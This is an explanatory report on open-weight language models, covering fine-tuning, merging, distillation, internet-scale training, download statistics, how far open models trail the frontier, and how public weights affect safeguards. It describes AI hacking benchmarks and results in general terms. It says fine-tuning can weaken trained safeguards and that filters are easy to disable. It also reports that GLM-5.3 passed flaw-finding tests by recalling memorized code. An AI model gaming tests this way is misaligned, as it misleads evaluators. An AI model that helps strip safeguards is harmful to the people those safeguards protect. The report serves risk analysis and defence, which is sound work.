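Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. At a "rank" of 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. The program trains only the 131,072 numbers in A and B, about 0.8% as many as W holds. A condenses the layer's 4,096 inputs into 16 numbers, and B expands those 16 into a correction for each of the 4,096 outputs. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B.

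LoRA trains only a small set of added numbers, on the assumption that a useful change to a model is much simpler than the model itself. That assumption usually holds for changes of style, format or tone, but holds less well for large amounts of new material. In 2024, Dan Biderman and colleagues at Columbia University and Databricks compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on large collections of programming and mathematical text. Models trained with LoRA learned less, but they also forgot less of what they could do before. A vet who wants a model to know this year's drug doses would do better to put the current list in the prompt than to rely on training to store every number correctly.

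The trained grids, called an adapter, fit in a small file. For Llama 3 8B, adapters of rank 16 on all the main grids contain about 42 million numbers, or 84 MB at 16 bits each. The owner can therefore keep one copy of the base model and switch between adapters, such as the Welsh one and the innkeeper. Alternatively, the owner can add BA to W permanently, quantize the result and upload it as a complete model that runs no slower than the original.

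Because W does not change, a program can also store each of its weights in 4 bits while it trains the adapter at higher precision. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington used this combination to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB graphics card. The 4-bit weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 4 or 5 GB, which leaves room on an ordinary gaming card for the adapter and the intermediate results of training.

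Training a model on a narrow set of examples can damage abilities the examples don't cover. It can also weaken the model's built-in safeguards, even if the developer doesn't intend this. Careful developers mix in some general examples and test the model on unrelated tasks before publishing it.

### What fine-tuning costs

The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

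LoRA skips part of this work, but programs often repeat some calculations to save memory, so the formula is still a fair guide. A dataset of 20,000 examples, each 500 tokens long, contains 10 million tokens. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on it for one pass requires about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. An Nvidia H100 can sustain around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, so it would finish in 20 minutes.

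In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put the price of renting a machine with eight H100 processors at $24 an hour, or $3 per processor. At that rate the run costs $1. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on the same examples would take just over an hour and cost about $3.40. Rents change with demand, but even at twice the price these amounts would be trivial compared with the cost of hardware for running large models at home.

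Someone who already owns a good gaming card pays only for electricity. An RTX 4090 might perform 6 × 10¹³ operations per second. At that rate, training the smaller model would take a little over two hours and use about one kilowatt-hour of electricity. These calculations assume a single successful run. In practice, people repeat the training with different settings, and collecting and checking 20,000 good examples takes far longer than any run.

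The largest models are still too expensive for most hobbyists. One user estimates that Kimi K3 needs 21 or 22 H100s just to run. Renting them at $3 an hour each would cost about $65 an hour, and training would require more memory.

### Merging

Merging combines fine-tuned models without any training. If two people have fine-tuned the same base model, a third can subtract the base's weights from each version to find what each person changed, and then add both sets of changes to the base:

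merged = base + a × (first model − base) + b × (second model − base).

The numbers a and b set how much each version's changes count. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in a Welsh version and 0.47 in a veterinary one. With a and b both equal to 1, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.53. A program repeats this for every weight, which takes minutes on an ordinary processor.

Two models can be merged by averaging their weights only if both descend from the same base. Models trained from different random weights may store similar knowledge in different places, and averaging them produces nonsense. Even with a common base, fine-tuning may have raised a weight in one model and lowered it in the other. Some methods therefore discard the smallest changes and, where the rest conflict, keep only those in the majority direction.

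Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, reported in 2024 that it had merged a Japanese-language model with two models fine-tuned for mathematics, all based on Mistral 7B, using an automatic search to find the best proportions. The merged model solved 52% of a set of Japanese mathematics problems, while the best of the three original models solved 30%. The result suggests that merging can combine skills that models learned separately. Many hobbyists' merges deserve more suspicion, because someone who makes fifty and publishes the one with the highest test score may have picked a model that scored well by chance.

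### Teaching a small model with a large one

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on what a larger "teacher" produces. One version trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These convey a lot of information, including which wrong answers were nearly right, but the developer needs access to them, which open weights make easy. A simpler version uses only the teacher's text. The developer sends the teacher thousands of questions, throws out the bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest.

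In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that simply fine-tuning a smaller model on a stronger model's reasoning, a method called distillation, can work much better than having the smaller model learn to reason by trial and error. It fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples that its new R1 reasoning model had helped produce. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size directly by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers, and that model solved only 47%.

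Fine-tuning can work with far fewer examples. In early 2025, a group led from Stanford University fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors, or about seven processor-hours, which would cost $21 at Karpathy's rate. The fine-tuned model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. Most of the ability must have been in the Qwen model already, since 1,000 examples are too few to teach mathematics from scratch.

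The teacher model's answers may cost more than the training. 凤凰网 gives list prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. Ten million tokens of answers would cost $44 from GLM-5.2 and $500 from Claude Fable 5. The choice of teacher depends on more than price, because American developers of closed models restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, and distillation has become a point of dispute between the United States and China.

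A student model learns its teacher's mistakes along with its skills. It also tends to do best on questions like those in its training examples, so a small model can match its teacher on school mathematics but do much worse on everything else.

### Training from scratch over the internet

All these methods need an existing model. Creating a new one means starting from random weights and training on around a trillion tokens or more, which takes many processors working together. In a data centre, each group of processors works on different text and, after every step, averages its proposed changes to the weights with those of all the other groups. Special high-speed cables make that exchange possible.

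Training a large model over the internet is impractical if the machines must exchange all their proposed parameter changes at every step. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one set of changes takes up 288 GB at 32 bits per number, and a 500-megabit-per-second connection would need 77 minutes to receive it. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this size, and the machines that trained it needed only about 40 seconds to compute a step.

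SparseLoCo reduces the data that participants exchange when they train a model together. Each participant trains its own copy of the model for 30 steps before communicating. It then calculates how much each weight has changed, divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. This shrinks a block from 131,072 bits to 896, making the message 146 times smaller, or about 2 GB for the whole model.

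Throwing away 98% of the changes would ruin the training if they were lost for good. Each participant instead keeps a record of what it has not sent and carries most of it forward:

sent = compress(0.95 × leftover + change)

new leftover = 0.95 × leftover + change − sent.

If a weight moves slightly in the same direction in every round, its leftover can grow to almost 20 times one round's change. Eventually the leftover ranks among the largest in its block, and the participant sends it. Random movements in opposite directions mostly cancel out before that happens.

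With 20 participants, each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the processors were busy 94.5% of the time. An earlier project, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, sent every change at 8 bits and waited 100 steps between exchanges. Its exchanges averaged 8.3 minutes, even though its model was one-seventh the size.

Lidin and colleagues say the participants used ordinary internet links, limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Each participant has to download about 2 GB from each of the others, nearly 40 GB in total, which would take about ten minutes at that speed. They report 70 seconds, which would require more than 4 gigabits per second. They may have meant 500 megabytes per second, in which case the participants had connections found in data centres but in few homes.

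The Covenant run also needed a way to check participants' work. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and Bittensor, a blockchain network, rewarded contributors, which gave people a reason to cheat by submitting useless changes or copying somebody else's. A program applied each participant's changes to the model and measured whether its predictions improved. Each participant received different text to train on, so if their changes helped more on random text than on their own share, they had probably not done the work, and the program lowered their score. It also scaled down unusually large changes so that no single participant could skew the model.

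### How the results compare

At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B over the whole run, with about 17 in an average round. This was the largest run of its kind when Lidin and colleagues published it in March 2026. They tested Covenant-72B, two earlier internet-trained models and two models from conventional data centres on the same questions. The table shows the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects on which guessing earns about 25%. The amount of computing comes from the formula used above for fine-tuning.

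| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10²³ | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research's Psyche network) | internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| K2 Diamond (LLM360) | data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
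| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did far better than the earlier internet-trained models, although Consilience's score comes from the first run of a project still under way. Covenant-72B also roughly matched the data-centre models while using less computing. It fell slightly behind them on some tests of common sense, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6% and Llama scored 84.3%. The models differed in training data and methods, so these scores can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, but they make it unlikely that SparseLoCo's compression seriously harms a model.

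But Llama 2 dates from July 2023, so comparing Covenant-72B with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B is a fairer test of where independent training stands. Qwen2.5-72B is an open-weight model of the same size and was eighteen months old when Covenant-72B appeared. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Alibaba reported 71.1% for its chat version, while Covenant's chat version scored 40.9%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the scores were 83.1% and 26.3%. Test conditions varied somewhat, but not enough to explain gaps this wide. Alibaba had trained its model on 18 trillion tokens, sixteen times as many as Covenant's, and had moved on to Qwen3.5 by March 2026.

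The hardware requirement also rules out hobbyists. Every participant in the Covenant run needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which are newer and more powerful than the H100. Sharing the work over the internet let several owners of such expensive machines pool them, but a person with one gaming card could not take part. The amount of text each participant processed per round implies that the whole run took roughly 250,000 processor-hours, which would cost $750,000 even at the H100's $3 an hour.

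Small companies have found it easier to start from an existing model than to train one from scratch, as Prime Intellect did with its later models. In 2025, it made INTELLECT-2 by improving QwQ-32B, a finished Alibaba model, with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than training from scratch because contributors spend most of their time having the model attempt problems, which they can do without contacting one another. Later that year, it made INTELLECT-3 by training further from the weights of a Chinese GLM model in a single data centre.

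Individuals can train a small model from scratch, mostly to learn how it is done. Karpathy's nanochat project, released in October 2025, trains a simple chat model with about 560 million parameters in four hours on eight H100s, for around $100. Hobbyists do not train frontier models, and no results so far suggest that they soon will. They start with models that large companies have paid to train and adapt them for their own purposes.

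### Counting downloads and derivatives

According to Hugging Face, independent developers have at times accounted for more than half of the site's downloads, but they mainly quantize, adapt and redistribute base models. Well-funded companies also build on existing weights. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the summer survey.

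Very few derivatives are widely downloaded. The summer survey found that 1.5% of the site's 2.96 million models, or about 44,000, received 99.2% of all downloads, and that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. In March, Hugging Face had reported that only about half of models fell below 200. The two surveys must use different counting methods, because the share would have reached only about two-thirds even if no model added since March had been downloaded.

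Small models get most of the downloads, but how small depends on which models are counted. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Many of the small ones cannot hold a conversation. The AI Wire's summary gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers for search engines and was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) leaves such models out and follows about 1,500 prominent language models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about 75% of their downloads, and those with 7 to 9 billion make up a third. People can run and fine-tune models of these sizes on a gaming graphics card.

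Lambert and Brand explain that the way Hugging Face counts downloads also favours small models. An automated test that downloads a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves it to a million customers may add only one.

Developers start from Alibaba's Qwen far more often than from any other model. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in its spring survey and 151,448 in the summer, when developers were adding around 200 a day. By late November the total had passed 170,000. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, Fortune (2026) reported. Part of the difference may come from other websites and looser definitions, since Hugging Face's spring figure rises above 200,000 if it includes every model tagged Qwen.

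Lambert and Brand use a stricter count, which excludes conversions for home use and any derivative with five or fewer downloads. By that measure, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. The newer Chinese developers have had much less success with adapters, perhaps because several of them, including Moonshot, publish almost no models with fewer than 70 billion parameters.

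These totals are also becoming a less reliable measure of how many people are involved. AI agents created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026, according to 凤凰网. An agent can carry out many of the steps described here, from downloading a model to uploading a converted copy, so one person can now publish derivatives at a rate that once required a group.

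## How far models that run at home trail the frontier

Hobbyists start from weights that companies have published, so what hobbyists can do depends largely on how good those weights are. On general tests in late 2026, the best open-weight model performed about as well as the best closed model from two to three months earlier. For hacking skill, most estimates of the lag are between four and seven months. Models that fit on a single home machine trail by more, probably eight months or longer.

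### How to measure a lag

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a formula for the capability lag:

lag = D − T.

An open-weight model's lag is how long before its release a closed model first reached the same score. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026 and scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

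Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 by then, but the formula doesn't count any lead that closed models have built up since T. The public's wait for a downloadable model as capable as the best closed one has to be measured from the closed model's release to the release of the first open-weight model that matches it. Nobody can measure this for the current leader until a match appears, but it can be calculated for Fable 5 from Raschka's dates. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it was level with Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old, so the lag was about two months. Of the open-weight models whose lags Raschka gives, it was also the first to pass Fable 5, which was 148 days old. By this count, Fable 5's level of ability was available only from closed models for almost five months.

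A lag measured on release day is also at its smallest, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published the weights in late July. Unless another open-weight model overtook K3 first, the lag had grown to about 195 days by the time Kimi K3.1 Pro replaced it. K3.1 Pro's own lag had reached 93 days by December 3.

### The best open-weight model of any size

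The release-day lags that Raschka calculated show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December. An organisation that refuses to use Chinese models is therefore about three months further behind than one that accepts them.

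Other estimates of the general lag are a little longer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly from Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of three months. By September 1, after Kimi K3 came out, Mozilla put the difference on the same index at 5 points.

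Mozilla also made its own estimate, using data from METR, a research non-profit. METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. Mozilla fitted trend lines to these ratings and found that open-weight models reach a given task length 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models' task length grows by a factor of 1.74 in that period, so when a closed model can manage a twelve-hour task, an open-weight one can manage a task of about seven hours.

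According to the same fit, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. A similar forecast has already failed. In June, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a line through past lags on one index and projected that the gap would close around December 3, though it warned against relying on a single benchmark. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

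The gap between open-weight models and the frontier may not follow a straight line. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it moves in cycles. A leading company finds a new way to improve its models and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and copy it. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the current era of agents. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but they have only three eras and chose different benchmarks for each. GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, kept its lead for six months.

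The gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3 entered one ranking of website-building skill in first place, according to Mozilla. On a test of professional work graded by experts, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The gap was larger on very long documents. On a test of retrieving several facts buried in a million tokens of text, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

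### What a single home machine can run

The leading open-weight models are far too large for ordinary home computers, so their lag behind the frontier does not apply to most hobbyists. In August 2025, Epoch AI separately estimated that models that fit on one top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier.

The estimated lag varies with the test. A July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, a score that OpenAI's o3-mini had passed six months earlier. It scored 71% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a score that OpenAI's o1 had passed nearly eight months earlier. Epoch warned that developers more often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

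*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that could generate at least 5 tokens per second on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout the period.

| Date | Best model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

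The drop in March 2025 must be a mistake, because Qwen 2.5 72B was still available and still scored 16. With that corrected, the best models that laptops could run did not improve between October 2024 and March 2025, then improved quickly. The article attributes the gains to mixture-of-experts models, heavier quantization, and better training of small models to reason. Memory bandwidth rose by only about half over the two years, which made models faster but did not change which ones would fit in memory.

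The article describes the rise from 10 to 47 as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months and compares it with Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. The comparison means little because the index combines test scores, and a model that scores 20 is not twice as intelligent as one that scores 10. The series also does not measure how far home-run models trail closed models, because closed models were improving over the same two years.

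In Mozilla's September data, the best open-weight model that ran on one graphics processor scored 40 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that ran on one server scored 52.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. These scores were 23 and 10 points below the top score. The leading closed score had risen from about 51 to 60 between early March and early June, or roughly 3 points a month. At that pace, the one-processor model trailed by roughly eight months and the one-server model by about three and a half.

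The lag at home is probably longer than eight months. Closed models improved unusually fast that spring, so the same 23 points may represent a longer lag at their earlier pace. Mozilla's single processor may also have been a data-centre chip with several times the memory of a gaming card. The scores are for full-precision models, and a dense model typically loses 1 to 3 points at 4 bits, which adds between ten days and a month to the lag.

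### Hacking skill

The general lag is a poor guide to when downloadable models will gain a particular dangerous ability. Governments have paid most attention to hacking, where testers can also check whether an attack worked.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It reports results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Someone like a data analyst could do 18 of them, while the hardest eight required at least ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

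On these tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

The second kind of test used simulated computer networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A model starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps in sequence to finish the attack. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs with up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking skill.

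From the two tests, AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. In unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025, it had found lags of 6 to 10 months. AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from only a few simulated networks. Those results also cannot show whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

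The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, but extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the hard steps.

Two other groups found similar lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2's general ability with that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and found that open-weight models trailed by 5.7 months. The length of hacking task that the leading models could complete doubled over the same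 period, so open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long.

### Kimi K3 and later models

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reports results on the simulated network and on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of milestones it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running any code on the target computer. The table also includes an average for the leading American models, taken from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

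| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | not given | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best |

Kimi K3 clearly outperformed GLM-5.2 and clearly trailed the leading closed models, which the agencies tested with their hosted safeguards switched off. K3's single complete attack matters more than its average result. Only four publicly released models, all closed, had completed that attack before. The agencies concluded that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure the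 attack could be completed. The agencies called the results preliminary because they could run only some of their usual tests.

In the summer of 2026, open-weight models still seemed some time away from matching Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected security teams in April. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said that GLM-5.2 was slightly better than Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at finding one common type of flaw. Dennison added that Mythos's real strength was turning flaws into working attacks, and that no open-weight model came close to matching it there.

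Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and it came close to Mythos Preview on at least one test. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That difference could easily be chance. On a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in showing that open rivals are dangerous, but others can repeat the ExploitBench test because it is public.

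GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview but still trailed the frontier, because the leading closed models had improved since. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen realistic multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different assessment. The same article gives the US government's estimate that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI by Lee and Barry (2026), found a longer gap for the same model. The analysis appeared two months after GLM-5.3's release, so part of the difference may come from counting back from a later date. The rest probably comes from the choice of tests.

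The gap may have narrowed again in November. The testing company Vals ran models on two simulated company networks. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, and that Daybreak, a hacking model OpenAI offers only to trusted partners, completed 81%. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol.

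IT之家's ExploitBench figures, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro about 8 points behind Claude Fable 5.1, are consistent with this. If K3.1 Pro's 74.7 is comparable with the 32% that the two governments measured for K3, Moonshot more than doubled the score in just over three months. The comparison is shaky because testers can set up and score the benchmark differently.

### What could make the true lag longer or shorter

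Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on a public benchmark's questions or very similar ones, which is much harder to do with a private benchmark. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, it scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. The two benchmarks test different skills, so training on public questions may not fully explain the wider gap on PortBench. Still, lags calculated from public benchmarks are probably too short.

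A test that has become too easy hides the gap between models. When CAISI gave models 30 advanced high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

People who use the models daily tend to see a larger gap than the benchmarks show. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind and most likely six, partly because its published scores came from running it at maximum effort, with more tokens than its rivals typically used. K3 beat Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work.

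Code memorized in training is a particular problem in tests that use real software. When GLM-5.3 looked for flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs, it could often recall the original code and compare it with the altered version. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular saw closed models do this too, so recall inflates the scores of both open and closed models, and its effect on the measured lag between them is uncertain.

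Other problems make open-weight models look weaker than they are. AISI did not tune its set-up for each model and thinks its results slightly understate their ability. Giving a model more tokens can make a large difference. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3-Codex's allowance from two million to ten million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Dennison said that Semgrep's results depended less on the choice of model than on the software around it, which can direct a model to the parts of a program worth attacking. Anyone can keep improving that software for an open-weight model long after its release.

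All these lags start from a closed model's public release, but its developer had the model earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate a delay of only 114 days for Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February. Counting from the end of training would make the lags several months longer. That matters for judging how far open-weight developers trail as researchers, but much less for comparing what the public can do with open-weight and closed models.

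These tests ran on data-centre hardware, which is much faster than anything at home. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8-bit weights, apparently the precision Z.ai uses for its own customers, and reproduced the company's published results. A hobbyist could not easily repeat the 100-million-token network test. Even Ziskind's four Mac Studios, which generate 14.7 tokens per second with a compressed K3, would need 19 hours to generate one million. An attacker can get around this by renting servers.

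### How much time defenders get

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, because developers of closed models can give trusted security teams early access to a model with a new hacking ability. A lag of 4 to 7 months gives those teams that long to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's selected partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Anthropic had expected many other companies to develop comparable models within six to twelve months, but GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Mythos Preview. The partners' head start was therefore shorter than planned, and organisations outside the programme did not have Mythos Preview during that time.

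Models that run on home machines lag further behind, but defenders cannot rely on the extra time because attackers can rent hardware to run larger models. Defenders can use the same cheap models to check their own systems. Semgrep used GLM-5.2 to find flaws for about $0.17 each, roughly an eighth of the cost with leading closed models.

Defenders cannot begin some of the work months ahead. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a security fix once its developers publish the code, even before users receive the update containing it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. However long defenders have known that such models were coming, Firefox users are exposed from when a fix becomes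 public until they install the update. Developers can reduce that exposure by shipping updates sooner after they publish a fix.

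## What happens to safeguards once the weights are public

Once a model's weights are public, whoever runs a copy decides which safeguards to apply. A company that hosts the model can apply most of the protections the original developer could, but a person running it at home can leave them out. The only protection that comes with the weights is the model's trained tendency to refuse.

### Who can still apply each safeguard

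| Safeguard | A company hosts the model | A person runs their own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and replies | The host can run them | Absent unless the owner adds them |
| Monitoring | The host can watch its own customers | Nobody but the owner sees the prompts |
| Bans | The host can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Later fixes | The host can update all its customers at once | The owner has to install the new version |
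| Withdrawal | The host can stop offering the model | The copy keeps working |
| Licence terms | The developer can sue a known company | The developer is unlikely to learn of a breach |
| Trained refusals | Present if the host uses the official weights | Present until somebody alters the weights |

Filters run outside the model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls them trivial to disable for anyone who has the weights. Filters still help people who want them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A school or a small business could run it alongside a downloaded model to catch accidents and casual misuse.

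People can use the same weights with a filter on one website and without one on another. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's own service with a filter active, and on another company's servers, which ran the official 4-bit weights without a filter. The audit can't isolate the filter's effect because K3's step-by-step reasoning was also on in the first test and off in the second.

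Monitoring catches misuse that a filter misses. A provider that keeps logs can notice when a customer asks a series of questions that each look innocent but together describe a plan. Hosts of open-weight models can do this too, but each sees only its own customers. Organisations that run GLM-5.2 themselves have to supply their own access controls, logging and monitoring, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. A person who runs a model at home decides whether their own use is monitored.

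Bans are weaker for open-weight models even when every host enforces them. Someone banned from a closed model loses access to it unless they can open another account. Someone banned by one host of Kimi K3 can go to another, or rent a machine and load the weights onto it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore look to hosts and model hubs for identity checks and monitoring, which they consider the main controls left after release. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, wrote the framework together. Z.ai has a commercial interest in open release, which makes its admission that developers lose most of their control somewhat more credible.

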